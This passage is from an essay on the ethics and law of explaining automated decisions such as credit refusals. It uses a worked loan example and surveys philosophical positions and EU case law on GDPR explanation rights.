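Vredenburgh argues that the duty to explain depends on the stakes. An institution that imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements must not use a procedure so opaque that it prevents people from learning how to follow the rules. If the institution distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation can be enough if all applicants are equally able to use it. Personal explanations also matter less where lenders use many different scoring models. If Ada can try five lenders with five different formulas, one opaque formula harms her less than it would if every bank used it.

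### Consideration and trust

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, consider how the lender decides as well as what it tells Ada afterwards. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes breaches them. Some are epistemic and concern accuracy, evidence the decision-maker ignores, and evidence it would be morally wrong to use. Others are practical and concern matters such as the rule that turns a prediction into a decision.

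Suppose Ada encloses a letter from her new employer showing that she moved for a permanent job. The lender's formula can't take the letter into account, so the lender ignores relevant evidence, however clearly it later explains her score. A loan officer could weigh the letter fairly and send back a one-line refusal, giving Ada proper consideration without telling her anything about it. So a duty of consideration doesn't by itself give her a right to an explanation, and a lender can breach it even with a transparent formula. An opaque model makes matters worse because nobody at the lender can tell what it relied on, or therefore whether the lender has done its duty.

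Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust. When people apply for credit, they agree to let a company use their data, but a system that learns from data may use it in ways that nobody could have described to them beforehand. Kim and Routledge argue that this consent is incomplete without some assurance that the company deserves trust, and that the company's willingness to explain decisions afterwards helps provide that assurance in a way nothing else does.

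In 2019, a couple applied for the Apple Card, and the husband got a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. An explanation would certainly have been useful, but something else could probably have provided the same assurance. A company could also earn trust by publishing independent audits, or by promising to compensate people it wrongly refuses. And explanations can win unwarranted trust, as the empty ones in a study of a nutrition app may have done.

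### Power that the public can check

Vredenburgh and Kim and Routledge both start from what the lender owes Ada. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the duty to explain is mainly a duty to the political community. The starting point is power, which Lazar defines as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same to you. The argument then has four steps:

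1. Good results are not usually enough to make power over others permissible. Whoever holds it must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it, which in a democracy comes from the public.
2. Procedures and authority both depend on publicity, meaning that the public must be able to find out whether the powerful meet these standards.
3. The public can find this out only if someone can explain how decisions come about and who makes them.
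4. So anyone who exercises power through an algorithm must be able to explain its use to the public.

Lazar defends the second step with the example of a town that appoints a thousand litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. If a stranger orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell whether the stranger is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. Lazar also claims that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals.

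This last claim is hard to accept as it stands. If an honest inspector checks a lender every year and finds that it treats similar applicants alike, the lender seems to treat them as equals even if they never read the report. But the inspector still needs to be able to check the lender, so the example doesn't refute the demand for explanations.

Lazar argues that a justification can't replace an explanation. A good argument for refusing Ada shows at most that the result was right, not how the lender reached it or whether the lender had the authority to decide. Even if a wise dictator could justify every decree, his citizens would still have a reason to overthrow him. This is a serious challenge to Babic and colleagues' view, at least for governments.

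Trials and trusted institutions help explain why people accept drugs that nobody understands. Lazar adds that doctors and patients want the same result. Ada and her lender only partly want the same thing. Neither wants her to default, but a lender that refuses someone who would have repaid loses about 600 euros, based on the profit figures in the letter to Ada, while that person may lose the chance to buy a car she needs for work.

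Because the duty is mainly to the public, the lender doesn't have to explain every refusal, but it must be able to explain its system, when asked, to any reasonably competent citizen. If publishing the details would let people game the system, the lender can explain them to the public's representatives instead. A regulator could therefore meet much of what Lazar's argument requires by inspecting the lender's formula in private, even if Ada learned nothing.

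The argument is also weaker for private lenders than for governments. A benefits agency acts in the public's name, and an online platform that enforces copyright law acts on the public's behalf. Most companies only have the public's permission to operate. Lazar thinks these companies must be able to show they have this permission, but that the procedural standards may not apply to them. Someone whose benefits an agency has stopped can therefore demand more under this argument than Ada can.

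### Defending the whole system

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is less confident that explanations empower the people who receive them. Suppose a child protection agency uses an opaque system, and a counterfactual explanation tells parents that they could keep their child if they moved to a new home and stopped drinking. They would have little choice but to comply, and no way to judge whether the advice made sense. The explanation would give them some control over the result, but it would also give the state more control over their lives.

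The parents' dependence is not a reason to withhold counterfactuals, because hiding the criteria would leave them just as dependent and less informed. Pamuk, like Loi and colleagues, objects that counterfactuals take the system's criteria for granted. Explanations of how a model weighs its inputs have a different problem because most people need experts to interpret them. Those experts often work for the companies that built the system, and they have interests of their own.

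Pamuk proposes a "system-level justification" instead. As in Loi and colleagues' proposal, the people responsible for a system would have to defend its aims and show how well it achieves them. They would also have to defend how its benefits and burdens fall on different groups. Under these demands, Ada's lender would have to defend predicting default rather than, for example, the hardship a loan might cause. It would also have to say how its rule affects young people and tenants, who probably move more often than others.

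The UK's 2020 A-level grades show what such a justification can achieve. The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic, and an algorithm predicted students' grades from their schools' past results, teachers' rankings and earlier exam results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had their grades lowered the most.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the system gives each school the same spread of grades as in previous years, and nobody at one school has recently got the top grade in physics. This year's best physics student there can't get it either, however much she knows. She could learn from a counterfactual explanation only that she would have done better at another school. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the overall distribution close to past averages. This was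 more useful, because the public could connect these choices with the results. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar. The algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and didn't break discrimination law, but many people thought it unfair that state schools had lost out again. Pamuk thinks citizens have to settle the standards for such a system politically, and that existing law can't do this for them. The case less clearly shows that a justification was necessary. Students could see that their grades were lower than expected before they knew anything about the government's aims. The results alone might have caused the protests, while people learned from the justification whom to blame.

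*Explanation < Justification* (Gillis and Simons, 2019) applies a similar idea to private companies. Gillis and Simons hold that an institution is accountable only if it has to justify its conduct to someone who can penalise it for an inadequate answer. A king who fears rebellion may govern more carefully, but he isn't accountable, because he doesn't have to justify his conduct to his subjects. Ada can't penalise her lender, so Gillis and Simons would have it justify its conduct mainly to regulators, who have the information, money and powers to act on its answer.

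### Is a right worth having if it rarely helps?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject a general right to have single decisions or whole systems explained. They argue that in most cases such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

If Ada's loan file contains the wrong date, a right to see and correct the file would be enough. If a neural network refused her and nobody understands why, the lender couldn't give her the reasons even if she had a right to them. If she suspects religious discrimination, a test on thousands of paired applications would reveal it much better than an explanation of her refusal.

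Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. Whether their rarity matters depends partly on what explanations cost. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 refusals a year contain a mistake that only an explanation would reveal, and one in ten of the people affected notices it. If explanations and advice cost 2 euros per refusal, the lender spends 200,000 euros to uncover 100 mistakes, or 2,000 euros each. That is a lot for a small loan but not for a mortgage. If only 0.01% of refusals contain such a mistake, the lender spends the same amount to uncover one, which would make the sceptics' case much stronger.

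Because the cases are scattered, they may support a right to an explanation. The lender could explain only one kind of decision if all the cases were of that kind, but if nobody can tell in advance where they will occur, it has to explain every refusal or miss some of them.

### When there is no reason to give

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, thinks people have good motives for wanting explanations, but that automated systems often can't satisfy those motives. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage and tells her that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. The explanation is true and may help her plan. But to know whether the criterion is fair, she also needs to know why the bank uses loan history. A long history might indicate that people handle credit responsibly, or only that they are well off, in which case using it could entrench inequality.

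Taylor argues that a person affected by a decision wants to know the motivating reason behind it. Software isn't an agent, so it has no such reason to give. The company may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Taylor adds that it may be impossible to identify which factors made the difference in a complex system. Even where it is possible, a right to explanation would require far more openness from companies than anyone ever demanded of bank managers.

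The comparison with a cloud overlooks the lender, which can answer questions about its own choices. Its staff chose the cutoff and decided to use the formula. If they kept years at an address as a factor in the formula only because it fitted the data on past loans, they can say so, and a regulator would find that useful. Taylor's objection is therefore stronger against questioning the software than against questioning the people who use it.

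Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, and compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which looks at what women face instead of what misogynists think. On this view, people can object to a system that consistently favours the rich, whatever produced the pattern. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well this approach would protect individual autonomy. It would do very little for Ada if her file contained a mistake, since one wrongful refusal among 100,000 would not be noticeable in the lender's statistics.

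### Do machines face a higher standard than people?

John Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics demand more transparency from algorithms than human officials can provide. People can't observe what happens in their own brains, and the choice blindness experiments showed that the reasons they give can be wrong. When officials explain a decision, we usually accept an account of their aims and beliefs. Zerilli and colleagues argue that we should accept a similar account of an algorithm's decision instead of demanding a description of its inner workings.

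Lazar answers that institutions can explain decisions without examining anyone's private thoughts. A loan officer can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she had and whether she treated similar applicants alike. The lender can provide the same information about an algorithm, so this demand holds people and algorithms to the same standard. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) goes further and argues that some situations require more transparency from algorithms than from people.

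One good reason to examine an algorithm more closely than a loan officer is that it may make many more decisions. A biased officer who handles 500 applications a year can affect at most 500 people a year, while a biased formula may affect 100,000, so even an expensive investigation of the formula could cost less per applicant. This reason isn't specific to machines, because a manual that 200 loan officers all had to follow would deserve the same investigation.

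### Why accuracy may not be enough

Other sceptics, such as Alex John London and Juan Durán, argue that a sufficiently reliable system doesn't need to be explainable. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) replies that even someone who cares only about results should be cautious about this argument. In high-risk settings, people usually make the final decision with advice from a system. Accurate advice improves their decisions only if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

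People often misjudge how much to rely on an AI system. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters given a system that was 85% accurate did worse and spent less time on the task than those given one that was 75% accurate. Ming Yin and colleagues found that people who believed a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who believed it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

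Explanations would not necessarily solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that feature attributions and counterfactuals have made little or no difference to people's performance in several experiments. These kinds of explanation also fail to help people predict what a system will do, so Buijsman infers that they don't produce understanding, and that the experiments are therefore little evidence of what understanding would achieve. This interpretation is reasonable, but it also means that the experiments don't support requiring explanations.

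Spatola (2024) provides some better evidence. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and others explanations too. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and still did when its accuracy dropped. Two other studies found that explanations reduced excessive reliance when they were designed to make the system's answers easier to check.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system led to better decisions despite these difficulties, the argument from results would favour using it. But other considerations, such as people's control over their own lives, would still count against it. In practice, then, someone must be able to explain the decision, though not necessarily every system that contributed to it. If an opaque model scores Ada and an officer simply approves the score, the officer can't explain the refusal. But if the model only flags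 payslips that may be forged, and the officer checks them and applies a rule she understands, she can explain the refusal without mentioning the model.

### One decision or the whole system

The table compares what four of these proposals could do for Ada in different situations. Vredenburgh asks for rules, reasons and advisers; Lazar asks for a system that the public or its representatives can check; Pamuk asks for a public justification; and Taylor asks for an evaluation of outcomes.

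| What the lender provides | Ada's file has the wrong date | Years at an address predict nothing | The rule is sound, but Ada would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, reasons and a free adviser | The adviser can find the mistake | Ada can ask for the evidence and see that there is none | She learns what to change |
| A system open to inspection | An inspector may find that files contain mistakes, but probably not hers | An inspector can find the fault | She gets no direct help |
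| A public justification | It doesn't cover her file | Critics can challenge the criterion | She can argue that the lender should take more risks |
| An evaluation of outcomes | Her case disappears in the averages | Repayment records can reveal the fault | She gets no direct help |

Researchers could find out which situation is most common by taking a random sample of refusals, checking every file against original documents, and lending to some of the refused applicants to see who repays. If most of the wrongful refusals came from mistakes in files, explanations to individuals would be more valuable. If most came from bad criteria, public justifications and evaluations of outcomes would probably help more people. Even then, improving the criteria would not resolve the complaint of the person with the wrong date in her file.

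### The last decision or the next one

Vredenburgh wants people to be able to correct past decisions and plan for future ones. Kim and Routledge similarly distinguish an explanation that helps a wronged person seek redress from one that helps her decide whether to opt out. A lender may have to give different information for each purpose. Ada needs to see the recorded date to correct the last decision, but if she wants to apply again, she needs to know how much a smaller debt would help.

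This disagreement is partly about how often people get a second chance. Researchers could follow refused applicants for several years and count how many got a loan after changing something, and how many got the original decision reversed. These counts wouldn't show whether particular explanations helped. The proportions will also differ between institutions. Many people can apply for another loan, but the students with A-level predictions had no time to improve them before universities allocated places, so advice about next time was nearly useless to them.

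### A means or a form of respect

Much of Vredenburgh's argument treats explanations as a means of protecting people's ability to pursue their interests. If a less burdensome measure protected that ability equally well, the case for a right to explanation would fail. Gillis and Simons think accountability also has value in itself, because giving and receiving justifications is part of what it means for citizens to govern themselves.

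Suppose two lenders make identical decisions and never make mistakes. Both let people influence their rules and tell them how to qualify for a loan. One also explains each refusal when asked, while the other replies that its decisions are none of the applicant's business. If that reply wrongs the applicant, explanations must be valuable for some reason other than preventing mistakes or helping people plan. The most plausible reason is that the reply treats the applicant as not entitled to an answer.

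No experiment can show whether withholding an explanation is wrong or only impolite. In the study of court decisions, people who received explanations felt more respected, but that doesn't prove the court had a duty to explain. A polite clerk might produce the same feeling without explaining anything. A philosophical argument would have to show why respect requires reasons rather than just a fair hearing or proper consideration. Lazar offers such an argument for political power, on the grounds that citizens can't authorise what they have no way of examining. That argument is harder to make for a lender that Ada chose from among several, and easier if every lender she could try uses the same score.

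## What a person needs to know to challenge a decision or change the next one

The information Ada needs from the lender depends on whether she wants to overturn the refusal or qualify for a loan next time.

### Who has to prove what

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes that information about a system can serve:

- Justification, as they use the word, concerns whether an institution should be using the system at all. The developers and the institution have to show that it is reliable and that its use is fair and legitimate. Applicants can't test this themselves, so they should get assurance that experts have.
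- Recourse concerns the next decision. Nobody has to prove anything about the last one, because recourse takes it for granted that the system was right. It is up to the applicant to change something.
- Contestability concerns the last decision. The applicant has to find the error, although most of the evidence may be in the lender's files.

To contest a decision, a person only needs information that shows a serious possibility of error, not proof that the decision was wrong. That possibility should be enough to start a review.

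Recourse works best when both sides want the same thing. If Ada pays off 5,000 euros, she gets her loan and the lender gets a customer who is more likely to repay, so the lender has little reason to mislead her about how to qualify. But if she says the lender discriminated against her, it may have to admit a fault or pay compensation, so it has a reason to withhold the relevant facts. Huang and Grote therefore treat recourse as cooperative and contesting as adversarial.

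This contrast is slightly overstated. A lender that refuses good customers because of wrong dates is losing money and might be glad to learn of the error. A lender that also sells debt consolidation could profit from advising everyone to deal with their debts first. Still, anyone designing a notice for applicants should assume the lender may not want them to find its mistakes.

### Discrimination and the personality test

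Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual explanation would reveal different kinds of faulty decisions. They start with discrimination, using Vredenburgh's example of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who scored "red" on a personality test.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *Are workplace personality tests fair?* (2014), Behm applied online in 2012 for hourly jobs at seven companies, including Home Depot, Walgreen and the supermarket chain Kroger, and all seven turned him down. He was an engineering student who had done similar work before and knew someone at his local Kroger store. Kroger's application included about 80 personality questions, which asked how far he agreed with statements such as "You are always cheerful." His red score indicated that he might ignore customers if he felt upset or angry.

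Most of the companies denied fault but suggested they could find him a job if he agreed not to take legal action. He and his father wanted the companies to change how they hired, so they filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against discrimination at work. ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* reported that the agency added the complaints against Kroger and PetSmart to an existing investigation. A later version of Kroger's application had only 12 personality statements.

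The most useful counterfactual for Behm would have been "you would have got an interview if you had done better on the test." If that is false, the test didn't decide the matter and he has no case. If it is true, he still has to show that his disorder lowered his score and that the disorder wouldn't have affected his work, for which he could point to his previous jobs. Another applicant with the same diagnosis and score might have no such record, and then the same counterfactual wouldn't help them.

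"If you had been white, we would have interviewed you" needs much less support. Huang and Grote argue that a person can rely on it even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have been enough. This seems right, because the size of a change doesn't affect whether the employer may take race into account. But a system can provide this kind of counterfactual only if race is one of its inputs. Ada's formula, for example, has no field for age, even though it probably gives young people fewer points by counting years at an address.

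### Patterns that don't fit and records that are wrong

A generally accurate model can also be wrong about someone because the pattern it learned doesn't apply to them. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue from people's habits and health history. It rates Yaojun, a vegan, as high risk, and he learns that it would not have if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron, so he can argue that he is one of the few people the model gets wrong.

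He can do this only because he knows about iron and thalassemia, and because the hospital happened to give him the counterfactual about his diet and not one about his sleep. His argument is also weaker than it looks, because thalassemia can cause anemia and fatigue, so the prediction may be right even if the reason for it is wrong. He has good grounds for a review, but the hospital shouldn't simply reverse the result.

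Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in data or calculations. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. The bank may have mistyped a figure, used old data or calculated the ratio wrongly. She will realise that something is wrong if she learns that a ratio below 35% would have been enough and she knows that hers is 28%, but not if she learns only that a larger deposit would have been enough.

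If Ada has lived at her address for four years but the lender has recorded two, the explanation "You would have got the loan if you had been there for four years" immediately shows her the mistake. "You would have got the loan if you had owed 5,000 euros less" is equally true of the formula but would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote recommend the simpler check of showing people their records, correcting any errors and running the application again.

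### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for evidence that should make a lender reverse its decision by its own standards, which is more than grounds for a review. They argue that counterfactuals don't provide this evidence.

Suppose an applicant scores 19.96 and learns that she would have got the loan if she had owed 50 euros less. This doesn't show that she should have been approved. Even if it is wrong to treat two such similar applicants differently, the mistake could be approving the one with slightly less debt. Sometimes neither decision is a mistake, for example when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18 and old enough to sign a loan contract.

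Corrected data are stronger evidence, because a lender that trusts its model has to accept the model's result for the corrected figures. New facts can also be strong evidence, even when the formula can't use them. Ada has a letter showing that she moved for a permanent job. Suppose 14% of people with her score default, but only 8% of those who moved for a permanent job. The lender loses money only on groups in which more than 10% default, so it should approve her. In practice, the lender probably doesn't have a default rate for people with such letters, so someone would have to estimate it.

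Freiesleben and colleagues defend the use of new facts by pointing out that free evidence, used well, never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. They also conclude that such evidence can't increase the number of wrong decisions, but it can for a lender that refuses anyone with more than a 10% risk of default. Suppose the lender approves 200 people, of whom 18 will default. It then learns something that divides them into two equal groups, one in which 5% will default and one in which 13% will, and it refuses the second group. It now wrongly approves 5 people and wrongly refuses 87. The lender earns more, but it makes 92 wrong decisions instead of 18.

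Their third kind of evidence is disagreement between models. Suppose the lender's method could have produced 100 equally accurate models, of which 70 would refuse Ada and 30 would approve her. Either the 30 or the 70 must be wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. That is a good reason for a person to look at her application, but it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If her details warrant a refusal, the lender picked one of the 70 models that got her right.

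### What people can change and what they can object to

Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual can't be expected both to advise a person on her next application and to reveal discrimination. The advice has to concern things she can change, which usually rules out the grounds for discrimination, such as race or age. For example, a lender that searches only for changes applicants could make will never test whether their religion affects the decision.

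The two sets of facts sometimes overlap. Ada can gain points for her address by waiting, and she can also object to the lender counting it. Behm told the newspaper that he could have lied on the test to seem more agreeable, but didn't think it would be ethical. If the test was unfair, the employer should have changed it, but a system designed to find easy changes might have recommended that Behm lie, since answers on a form are easy to change.

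Ruling out discrimination also takes more questions than giving advice. Suppose a hiring system interviews anyone who scores at least 20, and adds 2 points for men and 2 for white applicants. A Black woman who scores 16 would get 18 if she were a man and 18 if she were white, so neither change alone would get her an interview. A white man with the same record would score 20 and get one. With n suspect traits, each with one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is 3 for two traits and 1,023 for ten.

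If the system reported scores as well as decisions, changing one trait at a time would reveal the extra points in this example. But this method would miss a system that gave 4 points only to applicants who were both white and male.

### When one change causes another

A counterfactual that is true of the formula can still be bad advice. If Ada could earn 48,000 euros only by moving to another city, for example, she would lose her points for her address. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that people learn from a counterfactual where they need to get to, but not how to get there, and that changing one thing often changes others.

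Ada would get the loan if her income were 48 and everything else stayed the same. Suppose, though, that she would use 375 of every extra 1,000 euros she earned to pay off debt. Karimi and colleagues' method would work out the effect of a raise in three steps:

1. Use her present figures to find what is particular to her. If debt = u − 0.375 × income, then 10 = u − 15, so u is 25.
2. Set her income to a new value, for example 45.
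3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her debt falls to 25 − 16.875 = 8.125, so her score is 22.5 − 6.5 + 4 = 20.

A raise of 5,000 euros would be enough, so telling her to earn 8,000 more overstates what she needs. If she had to move to another city to get the raise, even 8,000 more would not be enough.

Karimi and colleagues search for the action that takes the least effort after counting these side effects. They compared their method with earlier ones for 50 people whom a model had classed as credit risks. The actions recommended by the earlier methods took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. For one 32-year-old man, the earlier methods recommended waiting six years, while the new method recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars less. These differences depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on causal equations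 they estimated by fitting straight lines to the data.

A lender rarely knows how all the parts of an applicant's life affect one another. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have proved that without a full causal model, nobody can guarantee that such advice will work. A lender could at least warn Ada that a new debt or another move might cancel out a raise.

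Following advice can also change a person's score without changing their risk. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2023) gives the example of a model that estimates someone's risk of Covid partly from their symptoms. Taking cough drops could lower the estimate, but the person would be just as likely to be infected. Similarly, Ada could borrow 5,000 euros from her sister, pay off half of her recorded debt and score 20, but she would still owe as much as before.

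### Choosing the convenient explanation

In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn that decision-makers can abuse recourse explanations. Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, so they can choose the one that suits their own interests. The name recalls p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only the one that gives the result they want.

Ada's lender might expect complaints if people found out that moving house counts against them. It could avoid these by sending each refused applicant a letter that says only how much more income would have been enough. Every letter would be true, but applicants would conclude that their earnings were the problem and wouldn't learn that the lender also considers how long they have lived at their address.

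Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should aim at understanding. Huang and Grote doubt that understanding is enough to contest a decision. An employer may have rejected a woman mainly for lack of experience. If she would have got the job had she been of another race, she still has grounds to object. Ada's lender can satisfy both demands by giving her the formula, because she can use it to work out how any change in her application would have affected the decision. If a model has thousands of weights, the lender has to choose what to mention, which makes Huang and Grote's objection much stronger.

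Even an honest lender would find it hard to choose well, because it would need to know a lot about Ada's life to tell which change would be easiest for her. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that a company would have to intrude further on people's privacy to find this out.

### Letting people ask their own questions

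Ada knows her own life, so Huang and Grote suggest letting her choose which changes to test. She could submit a limited number of altered applications and see the results. In the same way, Behm could have checked whether different test answers would have changed the result, and the employer couldn't have steered him towards a harmless counterfactual such as "if you had had a PhD".

Under the rules proposed in Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026), people would have 30 days after a decision to request access and could then ask up to 50 questions. The company would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision. If a change that ought to be irrelevant made a large enough difference to the result, the person could appeal and the company would have to explain the difference. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60.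 When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

Stewart also surveyed 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people with access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people without it in 1 of 11. Access may not be why they succeeded, as Stewart acknowledges, because lawyers prefer cases they can prove and judges may grant access to people with stronger claims. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such claims.

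Under the proposal, outsiders could use the answers to reconstruct a model or infer private information about other people. Stewart thinks a cap of 50 questions would prevent people from mapping a system, but it wouldn't protect a simple formula. If Ada knew that her lender used a weighted sum and reported exact scores, she could work out all the weights with three questions, raising each of her three figures by one in turn. The cap would protect complex models much better, but it would also make discrimination harder to find. Fifty questions are enough to test every combination of five suspect traits, but testing six traits would take 63.

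People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows everything about her habits but not which ones matter. A doctor can ask her the right questions, and Huang and Grote think a case worker could do the same for someone like Behm, who might not have connected his disorder with the test. Stewart also proposes running a standard set of tests automatically.

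A company could cheat by answering test questions differently from how it answers real applications, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart recommends unannounced inspections to catch this.

Stewart notes that about 4% of US consumers who use credit dispute their records each year, and that each dispute costs 5 to 10 dollars to handle. People a lender has just refused would probably use their rights more often. If one in five of 100,000 refused applicants asked questions, and handling each case cost 10 dollars, the lender would pay 200,000 dollars, plus the cost of case workers.

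These costs are easiest to defend when the model is opaque and people have reason to suspect discrimination. If the problem is a wrong record, showing people their files costs less. Asking questions would not help Ada use her employer's letter, because the formula has no input for it.

### A notice to Ada

With a formula as simple as Ada's, the lender could fit most of what she needs into a short notice. Using the same invented figures as the lender's earlier letter, it might begin with the cause:

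> Your score was 16. We calculated it as 0.5 × 40 (income) − 0.8 × 10 (debt) + 2 × 2 (years at your address), with income and debt in thousands of euros. We took your income from your payslips, your debt from a credit bureau and the date of your move from your application.

Ada can redo the sum and compare each figure with her own papers. If the date is wrong, she has found an error in the decision. She can't yet tell whether correcting it would get her the loan, because she doesn't know the cutoff. For that she needs the contrast:

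> We approve applicants who score 20 or more. You were 4 points short.

Now she can see that two missing years at her address would change the decision, while an error of 1,000 euros in her debt would not. She can also answer her own what-if questions with the formula. (If the model were opaque, the lender would have to answer them for her.) But she can't learn from the cutoff why the lender chose it, or whether the rule refuses too many young people. The notice then gives her a route to change:

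> If nothing else changes, you will reach 20 points by owing 5,000 euros less, earning 8,000 euros more or staying at your address for two more years. You can also combine smaller changes. Any new debt will lower your score. We will use the same formula and cutoff if you apply again within 30 months.

This helps her plan, and the promise protects her if the lender raises its cutoff while she is paying off her debt. It gives her no grounds for challenging the refusal, and it could even distract her from doing so. If the lender has the wrong date, she might spend two years paying off 5,000 euros to get a loan that she already qualified for, so she should check her figures first. The last part is the justification:

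> In a trial, 14% of people who scored between 15 and 17 defaulted. We lose money on any group in which more than 10% default. We count years at an address because recent movers defaulted more often than other people with similar incomes and debts, but we do not know why. If you have evidence that this pattern does not apply to you, such as a permanent contract, you can send it to us within 30 days, and a member of staff who has the power to approve your loan will review it.

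Ada can respond to this part by objecting to the lender's criterion and sending the letter from her employer. It won't help her find a mistake in her file, and it doesn't show that she would have defaulted, since 86% of people with similar scores did not. An auditor or a regulator would have to check the 14% default rate for her.

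## What the law requires affected people to be told

The lender's notice answers all four of Ada's questions, but few laws would require a notice this complete. European and American rules mostly require lenders to explain what produced a refusal. They rarely entitle the applicant to evidence that the score predicts default, and almost never to an argument that refusing her was right.

### What the GDPR covers

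Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan usually qualifies. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must still let the applicant ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

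Article 15(1)(h) entitles Ada to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. This information mainly concerns the causal question. Other parts of the regulation let her see the data held about her and have mistakes corrected, whether or not a computer made the decision. If the lender has the wrong date for her move, she has a right to see it and have it corrected, even if she gets no explanation of her score.

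On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bureau whose score is used this way therefore owes the person an explanation. For years, credit bureaus had argued that they only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions, and a bank could then say that it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

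### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court said what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer couldn't afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

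An Austrian federal court found that the bureau had violated the customer's right, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the bureau had already disclosed enough. The customer challenged this decision in a Vienna court. That court noticed that the information the bureau had disclosed suggested a particularly good credit rating, which made the refusal even harder to understand. It asked the EU Court what counts as meaningful information.

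The Court held that the bureau must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the customer understand which of their personal data the bureau used and how. The Court's reasoning starts from the right to contest a decision, which people can't use effectively if they can't find out what the decision was based on.

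Handing over the algorithm is therefore not enough if it is a complex formula that the customer can't follow, and neither is a detailed description of every step in the calculation. But Ada's formula has only three inputs, so a letter that showed it with her figures would probably meet the standard. SCHUFA's older scores would be harder to explain this way, since they drew on more than 250 criteria, according to a lecture by Blasek (2025).

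The words "actually applied" also suggest that an explanation has to be faithful. The surrogate described earlier reproduced every score in the lender's records from income and years alone. A letter based on it would get Ada's score right but leave out her debt, so it would misstate which of her data the lender had used. A letter containing only default rates would also fail, because it wouldn't explain how the lender had used her data. So on the Court's reading, even an excellent justification can't replace an explanation.

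The Court added that, for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, a national court might consider it sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court didn't say who chooses the change or how many changes a person should be told about, but "how far" suggests something more informative than one convenient example.

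A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR.

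### What SCHUFA has to explain

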